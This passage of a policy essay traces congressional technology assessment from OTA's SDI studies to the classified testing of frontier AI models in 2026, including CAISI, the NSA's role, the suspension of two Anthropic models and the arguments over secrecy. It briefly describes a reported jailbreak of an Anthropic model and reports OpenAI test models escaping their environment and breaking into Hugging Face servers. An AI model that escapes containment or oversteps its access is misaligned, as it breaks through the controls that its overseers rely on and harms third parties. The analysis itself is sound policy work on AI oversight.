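Congress then asked OTA for a fuller study of SDI that would cover whether the system could survive an attack and whether anyone could write reliable software for it. OTA delivered a classified version in August 1987. Its staff and the Pentagon spent much of the following year arguing about what the public could read. *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* came out in 1988 without its last three chapters, which dealt with Soviet countermeasures, including attacks on the defence itself. OTA could publish only brief, general conclusions on these subjects.

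The chapters on software fared better. OTA judged that the system had a significant probability of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. Programmers could not test the software under realistic conditions, since nobody could stage a large nuclear attack, and they could not foresee everything an enemy might do. Computer scientists could dispute this reasoning in public because it used hardly any secret data. SDI's defenders did, suggesting for example that designers could divide the system into more independent parts.

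Members of Congress could read the full report if they followed the rules for classified documents. The deletions from the public version concerned how well the defence would survive an attack and how an enemy would respond to it, which were the central questions in the dispute, as they had been in 1969. The Pentagon had a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret, because a detailed list of a system's weaknesses is useful to an attacker. But readers of the public version could not tell whether the deletions protected national security or shielded the programme from criticism.

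The American Physical Society studied beam weapons in a similar way. Its panel had security clearances, and the government checked the text for several months before the society published it in 1987. The panel thought it would take at least a decade of research just to find out whether such weapons could work. The two groups reached compatible conclusions, which is some reassurance, but they drew on much of the same secret information and a fairly small community of experts. Congress repeatedly gave SDI less money than Reagan asked for. OTA's influence on this is hard to judge, because the programme was expensive and already had many opponents. No country has deployed the space-based beam defence that Carter examined.

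### Why Congress closed OTA

The Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 and promised to shrink the government, beginning with Congress itself. OTA cost about $22 million a year. The House voted at one point to keep a smaller version, but the Senate did not agree, and OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* treats the closure as part of this drive to cut spending. Critics at the time also said that OTA's reports came too late to inform votes and that other agencies could do the work. *The OTA Legacy*, the office's own account, responds that OTA's analysis was deeper and more technical than that of the other agencies. A third explanation is that conservatives never forgave OTA for its work on SDI.

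The timing does not support the SDI explanation for OTA's closure. OTA stayed open for eleven years after Carter's paper, although Republicans held the White House for nearly nine of those years and the Senate until January 1987. Some prominent Republicans, including Senator Orrin Hatch and Representative Amo Houghton, defended OTA. Resentment over SDI may still have made it an easier target.

Budget cutting explains more of OTA's closure. According to figures in R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018), since 1985 Congress had cut the staff of the Congressional Research Service by 29%, of the General Accounting Office by 41% and of House committees by half. But those bodies survived, so the cuts don't explain why OTA was eliminated. It was probably eliminated partly because it had few people to fight for it. It served committees more than individual members,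 and only 12 members sat on its board. Bruce Bimber argues in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that OTA had protected itself by staying neutral between the parties. Neutrality kept it from making many enemies, but it also meant that no party would lose much by closing it.

### European offices

European parliaments had been copying OTA, and they continued to do so after it closed. France set up a parliamentary office in 1983 in which members of parliament lead the studies, so at least a few politicians know each report well. The British Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, became known for briefings of about four pages, which have less depth but largely avoid the complaint about lateness. The German parliament has relied since 1990 on an office run by a research institute in Karlsruhe.

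The Danish Board of Technology, founded in 1986, changed the method most. In its "consensus conferences", a panel of ordinary citizens questions experts over several days and then writes its own conclusions. This method suits questions about what people will accept, such as the uses of genetic engineering. It would be hard to use for missile defence, because the citizens would need security clearances. Despite the board's good reputation abroad, Denmark ended its public status in 2011 to save money, and it continued as a foundation.

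### Technology assessment returns to Congress

The General Accounting Office carried out a trial technology assessment in 2002 on biometrics, such as fingerprints, for border security. It became the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2004, and in January 2019 it formed a separate team for science and technology. This team publishes full assessments, with policy options in the style of OTA, and two-page summaries of new technologies. GAO has some advantages over OTA because it has a legal right to most agencies' records and has long handled classified ones. But its main job is auditing, and it has no board of members of Congress from both parties to choose subjects and defend the work.

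Congress asked the National Academy of Public Administration to study whether this was enough. The academy recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and creating a small office for a science and technology adviser. As the Congressional Research Service notes, the academy did not evaluate bringing back OTA, because Congress had been building up GAO instead, so its report is weak evidence against a revival. Harvard's Ash Center proposed a successor, the Technology Assessment Service, in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*. Congress could also reopen OTA by funding it, because it never repealed the 1972 Act.

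Supporters of a revival would have to show that a new office could do something GAO can't. That is unlikely to be working faster, since OTA was slow. A bipartisan board might make the new office's findings harder to dismiss, as OTA's did when the Pentagon attacked Carter's paper, although that board could not prevent OTA's closure in 1995.

GAO's work on AI is limited by its lack of access to company information, a problem neither arrangement would solve. In *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (2025), GAO tried to estimate the technology's energy and water use and its risks to people. It found firm conclusions difficult because the technology was changing quickly and companies did not disclose some key technical information. One option it gave policymakers was to encourage developers to share more data. In a short paper on AI agents that September, GAO cited a test in which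 the best agent completed about 30% of software tasks on its own, but that figure was bound to be out of date within months. Carter could assess beam weapons because the government held the secret information and let him see it. Private companies hold most of the important information about AI, and a security clearance does not entitle anyone to it.

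## Classified testing of frontier AI models in the United States

The US government needs access from AI companies to test their frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. It first got access through voluntary agreements between the companies and a small civilian testing centre, which published some of its results. In 2026 the government gave the leading role in testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, and made much more of the testing secret.

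### From a safety institute to classified settings

On 20 November 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The institute chaired it, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The first members came from the Pentagon (including the NSA), the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories. They planned to test models on subjects such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, hacking and conventional military power. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

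These partners were useful because most AI researchers can't tell whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is right. A weapons designer can, but publishing that judgment would confirm the answer for everyone else. Some results would therefore have had to stay secret no matter who ran the tests.

On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). MeriTalk quoted him complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre stayed within NIST and became the government's main contact for AI companies that wanted their models tested.

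On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allowed testing in classified settings. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. CAISI published only some of these evaluations.

In a capability evaluation, testers give a model tasks, such as breaking into a mock company network, and count how many it completes. Companies often gave CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This makes sense because when a model refuses a task, testers learn about its safeguards but not what it could do without them. Outsiders can rarely repeat these tests because they only get the version with safeguards.

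### Section 3 of the order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things.

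The first was a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how good AI models are at hacking and other cyber tasks. The departments also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model meets it after consulting other officials. The benchmark covers a much narrower range of dangers than TRAINS did, since section 3 does not mention biological or nuclear weapons.

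The details of such a threshold can greatly affect which models are covered. Suppose the benchmark had 100 independent tasks and a model were covered if it completed at least 60. A model that completes 55% of such tasks on average would reach 60 about 18% of the time by chance. Giving the model more attempts or better software tools could also raise its score to the threshold. An outside statistician could easily check a public benchmark for such problems, but only people with clearances can check this one.

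The second was a voluntary framework under which a company could ask the government whether a model it was developing was covered. The company could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which it would choose with officials. These partners could use their early access to find and fix flaws in their own systems, for example. The order sets no limit on how long they can have the model before everyone else, so the public could wait considerably longer than 30 days.

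The order does not mention CAISI, although the Commerce Department had described it as the industry's main contact less than a month earlier. The three departments only had to consult Commerce, through NIST's director.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises the government to require a licence or approval before a company develops or releases a model. This clause limits what officials can claim section 3 allows, but it doesn't stop them from using powers they have under other laws. A company couldn't enforce the clause in court, because the order creates no legal rights against the government.

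In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified some likely gaps. Major companies might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also warned that government systems holding sensitive details about many companies' models would attract attackers.

### Two models withdrawn in an evening

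Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different power, export control. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to cut off all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and its own employees, from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to make sure it complied. In a later lawsuit, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the nonprofit Protect Democracy wrote that Anthropic did this within 90 minutes and that officials had never before used this power to restrict access to an AI model.

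An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish the text, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* noted soon afterwards. The directive's existence is therefore well established, but the reason for it is known mainly from the company that received it.

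Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get a model past its safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known flaws. It said other public models could find them too, without a jailbreak.

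If that was all the evidence, withdrawing two models from hundreds of millions of people was a great overreaction. But Anthropic was losing business and had an obvious interest in making the evidence look weak, and officials may have known something they did not share. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026). The reversal could mean that officials corrected a mistake or that Anthropic had fixed a real problem.

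The government had also helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic said that it, the government and other testers had spent thousands of hours testing without finding a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published enough for outsiders to tell whether the June finding contradicted those tests or whether officials decided to tolerate less risk.

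### CAISI stops publishing

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. He cited a *Wall Street Journal* article of 9 June (Budd, 2026). Budd supported a role for the NSA and praised its expertise. But he pointed out that CAISI's published work had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and he asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible".

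DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so outsiders could run their own tests and compare the results with CAISI's. Companies choosing an AI model could use both sets of results. The case for secrecy also seems weak here, because an attacker could already study the same models.

Budd also thought the order let the NSA's director decide which assessments to share with developers and researchers. The director makes "such a determination", an ambiguous phrase that could refer to sharing the assessments but more naturally refers to deciding whether a model is covered. If a senator who follows the subject is unsure who controls the results, researchers who want to see them will have trouble knowing whom to ask.

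Nobody has published the instruction to CAISI, so reports about who gave it and why are hard to check. The halt itself is easier to establish, as the Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. The centre may have had no legal duty to continue publishing. The Congressional Research Service noted that the centre's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had not provided for public transparency about testing.

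### A framework that only companies could read

On 3 August an unnamed White House official announced that the framework had been complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework. The official seemed to accept that the framework was unclassified, but said this didn't mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) then reported, citing three unnamed sources, that the White House had no plans to release the framework.

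Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed on White House meetings. They said a covered model is closed (the company keeps it on its own computers) and has both state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks." During the 30-day review, the company would store the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

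If this account is right, the framework has two important gaps. First, a model that is very good at hacking could escape review because it is no longer state of the art, even though an attacker could do just as much harm with it as before a rival released a better one. Second, the framework leaves out open models, which people can download and run themselves. A company can withdraw a closed model within hours, as Anthropic did, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one of the same ability. The framework's drafters may have judged that open models were not yet dangerous enough, or that a voluntary scheme would not reach the foreign companies that make many of them. Without the text, it is hard to know whether they considered this problem.

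### The records suit

Protect Democracy requested records about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It asked for the framework's text, the terms on which companies took part, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the arrangement, but not for the classified benchmark or threshold. It also asked for records on GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws that the same order had created.

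The complaint cited a July incident to show that openness was possible. AI models that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts of what the AI agents had done. Protect Democracy argued that researchers working on this danger could not find out whether the government's reviews tested for it. That criticism is fair, though publishing an investigation of a past attack is easier to justify than publishing the details of a test that companies have yet to face.

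On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it refused despite a September agreement with the nonprofit. The government did provide an index of the 30 records it withheld, which total 60 pages. The table follows the description in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

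| Records withheld | Pages | Date | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | National security, another law that protects the information, internal deliberations |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security, another law that protects the information, confidential business information |

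Even without the documents, the index shows that the messages about trusted partners began more than a month before the date on the framework, so the government was deciding who could have early access to a model before it had finished the rules. The government also listed the draft order as its record of the legal authority for the framework, which suggests it may not have a separate document explaining that authority.

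The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, so the government's use of it seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August. The official may have been imprecise, or somebody may have classified the framework later, which American rules allow under certain conditions. The government claimed in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Parts of the framework may reveal something about the secret threshold, but it is less clear why a company's duty to keep access logs should be secret. By early November no court appeared to have ruled on the exemptions.

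### A small centre and a powerful agency

The Associated Press gave the fullest account of what had become of CAISI in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which ABC News ran on 8 November. The centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By comparison, Congress was spending about $22 million a year, unadjusted for inflation, on the Office of Technology Assessment when the office closed in 1995.

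The centre had also lost two directors. The government fired the first within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was filling in.

Two former officials, who withheld their names to protect current staff from reprisals, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House. The two reports are consistent, but neither includes a document setting out a new chain of command.

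Some critics fear that political officials could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others hope that working closely with the White House will bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, since the centre could gain influence while losing the independence that makes its findings useful. As long as it publishes nothing, outsiders are unlikely to notice if anyone changes a finding.

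The NSA's role is better documented. The order puts its director in charge of deciding which models are covered. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August the agency's deputy director publicly called for access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part. The NSA was a sensible choice because it has more expertise in hacking than a centre with $10 million a year could hire. But that expertise is of limited use for judging biological risks, which TRAINS had covered with help from other agencies.

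### "Rejected or pulled back"

On 6 December Axios published *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an article about how the voluntary system works in practice. In it, VandeHei (2026) claimed that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to a secret regulatory regime. He named no models, gave no dates and cited no source, not even an anonymous official.

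Some cases that might fit VandeHei's description were already public. The Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. These three models could count as "several". VandeHei seems to mean other, unreleased models as well, but nothing he published would let anyone confirm that.

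The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had already argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the system was voluntary in name only. It pointed out that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic, though it acknowledged that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate. It worried most that secret rules could let a president hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's for political or financial reasons.

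The public evidence supports part of this argument. The government has compelled one company to suspend access and has asked another, OpenAI, to delay a broad release, which OpenAI did. But a company might also agree to a delay because it shares the government's concern, or because it wants officials on its side if something goes wrong. Nobody has shown that OpenAI would have faced an export-control directive if it had refused. Calling the arrangement a licensing system in practice would require knowing what happens to a company that refuses, and there is no public case of a refusal.

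The Congressional Research Service's July paper mentioned the Anthropic suspension in a single clause. It treated the suspension as separate from the order's voluntary approach and suggested that Congress consider how the suspension might affect companies' compliance with that approach. This seems right. Although the order is voluntary as written, companies can reasonably treat it as compulsory because the same government has other powers and has recently used them.

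### The cryptography findings

The weaknesses that AI companies found in encryption in 2026 are a much better case for secrecy than the framework is. Encryption keeps messages and payments private with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Anyone who discovers a shortcut weakens every system that relies on the same problem.

According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. He wrote that private talks about this had been going on since the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to newer encryption standards, designed to withstand quantum computers. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each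 had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or explain their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards.

A weakness can be real without being an immediate threat. Suppose the best known attack on a code takes 2¹²⁸ steps. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years to finish it. A shortcut that cut the attack to 2¹⁰⁰ steps would make the code about 270 million times easier to break, but the attack would still take 40,000 years. If a second shortcut cut it to 2⁸⁰ steps, it would take two weeks.

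Publishing the first shortcut could help someone find the second. Attackers would know where to look from the algorithm's name alone. A software company can often fix an ordinary flaw in days, but replacing encryption across the internet takes years. An eavesdropper can also record encrypted messages now and read them once a good enough attack exists, so switching to better encryption later would not protect those messages.

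The government and the companies could still give the public information it can act on. For example, people who run computer systems can move to the newer standards without knowing how the old ones fail. Similarly, in October 1961 a Pentagon official announced that American nuclear forces were superior without mentioning the satellites that had provided the evidence.

Still, secrecy means that a bank using several kinds of encryption can't tell which one to replace first, and outside mathematicians can't check whether the weakness is worse than the companies think. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, has provided some independent checking. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and also saw no immediate threat. Two companies separately reached similar conclusions,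 which is further evidence that the problem is real and suggests that a third group could find it.

The government appears to have gone beyond keeping the findings secret. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cited two unnamed people in reporting that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. According to the story, Anthropic had been holding back since October, and Google had virtually stopped in November. VandeHei also reported the request but was not sure that every company had complied. Several news organisations have now reported the pauses, but the same few people may have talked to all of them, which would make the agreement between the reports weaker evidence. Altman did say publicly that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees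 the results.

Reuters's sources also said the NSA was considering several rules. People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography, the NSA would see any important finding first, and companies would have to limit customers' ability to look for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

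Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. The rules could still work if secrecy lasted until most people had changed their encryption, but the timing makes this difficult. One of Reuters's sources cited estimates that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers needed only a model as good as Anthropic's was in October 2026, they could have one in January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish changing their own encryption until the first half of that year, and many other organisations will take longer. Chinese researchers would still have to choose the right problem and spend enough computing power on it, so the secret could last longer than 90 days, but it would be unwise to count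 on it lasting for years.

The pause also stops American researchers from finding out how serious the weaknesses are. This matters to defenders as well as attackers, because a much faster attack would justify replacing some systems immediately, whatever the cost.

The first-look rule is especially sensitive because the NSA has two jobs. The agency protects the government's secret communications, but it also breaks other people's codes, so it might prefer to exploit a weakness quietly rather than have everyone fix it. In December it chose to warn the public sooner than the companies had expected. A rule would have to cover future cases in which a weakness is more useful to the agency and easier to hide.

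Requiring clearances would also leave fewer people able to find mistakes. AI companies employ many foreign experts, who would need exemptions or have to leave the work to Americans. One of Reuters's sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own research if the government classified it.

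## Arguments for and against secret AI evaluation

Most people in this debate want the government to publish some, but not all, of the information about its AI tests. In September 2026, 28 groups, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked President Trump to release the framework produced under Executive Order 14409. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which the groups signed, accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some of it. The disagreement is mostly about which parts to withhold and who should check them.

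### The case for secrecy

A realistic test of hacking ability is partly a guide to hacking, which is one reason to keep it secret. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticises the order but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Publishing the questions would also make the scores unreliable, because developers train models on text from the internet, and a model that has read the answers can score well without having the skill.

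The NSA can also write questions that nobody else could. If the agency knows of an unreported flaw in a popular program, it can test whether a model finds it and be sure the model isn't just remembering it. The agency couldn't publish that question without revealing the flaw.

Supporters also expect companies to reveal more in private. Ferren and Nguyen make much of this case in *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Nguyen argues that only the companies can see what their newest models can do, so the government needs "honest exchange rather than performative reassurance". A company that expected testers to publish every weakness might send them a less capable version or stay out of a voluntary scheme.

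Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared that findings might reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). This is a commercial reason for secrecy and has little to do with attackers. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had published some of its evaluations, and this evidently did not drive companies away.

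Matthew Ferren sees the order as an attempt to give defenders early access to a powerful model, so they can fix their systems before attackers can use anything similar. He doubts this will work well, because finding flaws is often the easy part, and places such as school districts and water plants struggle to install the fixes. Other developers may also soon match the model. If he is right, the argument for giving defenders time supports keeping secrets for months rather than years.

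Finally, officials tend to act on warnings from security agencies. In June the government got two Anthropic models withdrawn within an evening, which a published report from a small civilian centre would have been unlikely to achieve. But a quick response doesn't show that the warning was right, and officials sometimes ignore secret warnings. The United States went on to bomb North Vietnam even though several of President Johnson's closest advisers had taken part in a secret war game in which the bombing failed.

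### The case against secrecy

Protect Democracy, the nonprofit suing for the framework, received 132 almost completely redacted pages in September. Its lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, then said in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) that secrecy invites corruption and "mistakes that could be avoided with greater transparency". Officials might delay a model that poses little danger, or approve one that poses a lot. A company will notice a delay and complain, even if it can't see the reasoning, but it has no reason to complain about an approval. Outside checks therefore matter most for the dangers that officials miss.

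Defenders can point out that secret work can still get independent review, as when experts with defence experience checked the Office of Technology Assessment's paper on space weapons, but somebody has to arrange that review. Hickok notes that the order doesn't require unclassified summaries for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office.

Such a review is more valuable because the NSA helps write the benchmark and its director decides which models meet the threshold. People who write a test usually understand it best, but they are badly placed to notice what they left out. The agency may also have an interest in the outcome. *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues) includes a prediction by Jen Roberts that the order will give the United States an advantage in offensive hacking. If that is right, the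 NSA would be judging when to release a tool that it would like to have before everyone else.

Some critics worry more about competition. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House showed the framework to a selected group of technology companies, and smaller and open-source developers were largely absent. The coalition says this could entrench the largest companies. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that they may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria.

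The harm to small developers seems limited, because few of them could build a covered model and the framework reportedly leaves out open models. They probably lose more by having no say in rules that may later apply to them. Small security firms could also lose customers if a competitor gets early access. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reported that roughly 100 organisations had such access in August and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

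People on the left and right fear favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews of the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute welcomes the executive order's rejection of licensing but is uneasy about the government's growing role in picking frontier models and trusted partners.

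Nobody has shown that officials have picked favourites for political reasons, but outsiders would struggle to find out under the present arrangement. Suppose officials review 20 models in a year and delay ten of them, including all five from one company. If the delays were random, the chance of all five of that company's models being delayed would be about 1.6%. With a public list of decisions, anyone could spot the pattern and ask about it, though the explanation might be that the company builds more dangerous models. Without a list, each company knows only its own record, and five delays out of five could look like normal treatment.

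Hickok's other main complaint is that the order covers hacking but leaves out privacy, civil liberties and public safety. The order also leaves out AI's effects on jobs and on the mental health of people who confide in chatbots. Secrecy doesn't directly cause these omissions, since a secret test could cover mental health and a public one could be limited to hacking. A narrow test may also be better than a vague one that tries to cover everything. But an intelligence agency is poorly suited to studying these other harms. Finding out whether a chatbot makes lonely people worse off takes months of observing ordinary users, and most of the psychologists who know how to do this don't have security clearances and don't need them.

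### Four things that can be secret

Many of these arguments apply to only one part of an evaluation. The government could hide the test items (the questions and tasks), the threshold, the results or the decisions, and it could hide any one of these without hiding the others.

| What could be secret | Best reason to hide it | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Attackers could learn from them, and developers could train models on them | The chance to find bad questions |
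| Threshold | A company could aim just below it | Knowing which models officials will review |
| Results | They show attackers which models are worth misusing | A way to compare models and find errors |
| Decisions | They may hint at a dangerous finding | A way to spot favouritism and delay |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. Outsiders with clearances can still check them, and testers can publish old questions once they have replaced them and the flaws those questions exposed have been fixed.

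It is less clear whether thresholds should be secret. De Mooy points out that export-control rules have for decades included published figures, such as encryption key lengths, so companies could work out their obligations while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computing used in training, which a company knows before it starts. One bill in Congress would set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵.

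A compute threshold is only a rough guide to danger. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below the American threshold and only just above the European one. De Mooy would use a public threshold as a first screen and follow it with classified tests of the model's abilities. That seems sensible. A company might also try to make its model score just below a published limit on those tests, but this is hard to do accurately without seeing the questions. Keeping the questions secret therefore makes it safer to publish the limit.

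Whether to hide results depends on what attackers can find out for themselves. Once a model is on sale, a capable attacker can try it, so hiding its score mainly keeps information from customers and researchers. Results from a version without safeguards are more sensitive, because attackers could learn from them how much they would gain by bypassing the safeguards. Testers could publish only a broad grade for that version, or delay publication until the company has strengthened its defences.

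Secrecy is hardest to justify for decisions. De Mooy argues that classification should protect technical findings but not "the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself". She wants yearly statistics, written reasons, a right of appeal and a short list of permitted outcomes, such as release, release with conditions or a fixed-length delay. Under her proposal, if the time ran out, the company could release its model unless officials named a legal power to stop it.

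The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raises the question of what happens if the 30 days end while testers and developers still disagree. Release by default would answer it, but a slow or understaffed agency might then let a dangerous model through. A public decision to delay a model can also reveal what testers found. For example, the NSA could give away a finding by publicly holding back a model over the model's work on a particular code. That would justify withholding the reason for a while, but it seldom justifies hiding the delay.

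### The proposal for outside assessors

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, contains the most detailed plan for checking the NSA's work without publishing its test items. Liu proposes that federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) run the tests. The candidates include those at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University, which already do classified work on computer security.

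The officials who write the classified benchmark now would still write it. When a company volunteered a model, the Pentagon would assign the testing to a centre, and the company would give that centre direct access to the model. Staff would run the tests in an isolated environment and keep full logs. Their classified report would state, for each standard, whether the model exceeded the threshold, fell short of it or had an undetermined result, and would explain the methods and limitations. The NSA's director would then decide whether the model was covered.

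Liu estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. Even the low estimate for the first year is three times CAISI's budget. If the money isn't available, Liu suggests a smaller one-year pilot.

The model for this is FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud computing services. Accredited assessors test a service and write a report, and officials decide whether to accept the risk. Liu's version improves on FedRAMP in one way, because cloud companies generally pay their own assessors, while AI companies would not pay the FFRDCs. But AI companies could not look up a requirement they thought an assessor had misread, whereas cloud companies can because FedRAMP's security standards are public.

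The centres would also be less independent than the memo suggests. Liu argues that they have no stake in the result because AI companies don't fund them, but the Pentagon does. The NSA sponsors the communications and computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that centre would be an odd first choice for checking the agency. Such a centre can argue with its sponsor, as RAND did in the 1940s and 1950s, but RAND was unusually free to choose its own work.

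Another limit is that the centres would apply a benchmark written by others. They could catch a badly run test or inconsistent treatment of two companies, but would be less likely to correct a benchmark that measured the wrong thing, unless their task included reviewing it. The plan would still be a clear improvement, because a separate team's written record makes it harder for a director to reach a convenient decision unnoticed. It would be better still if the director had to explain in writing any decision that went against the centre's findings.

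Liu's second proposal has much smaller drawbacks. NIST would invite comments and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. The memo gives the example of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a government partnership with industry that began in 2021 without clear rules for joining. Its first members were mostly very large companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and government advisers later asked for clearer requirements. Liu wanted the criteria published before any partners were chosen, but OpenAI had already given a small group of trusted partners early access to GPT-5.6 in June, before the memo appeared on 9 October. Published criteria would still help the organisations that apply next and would reveal almost nothing to an attacker.

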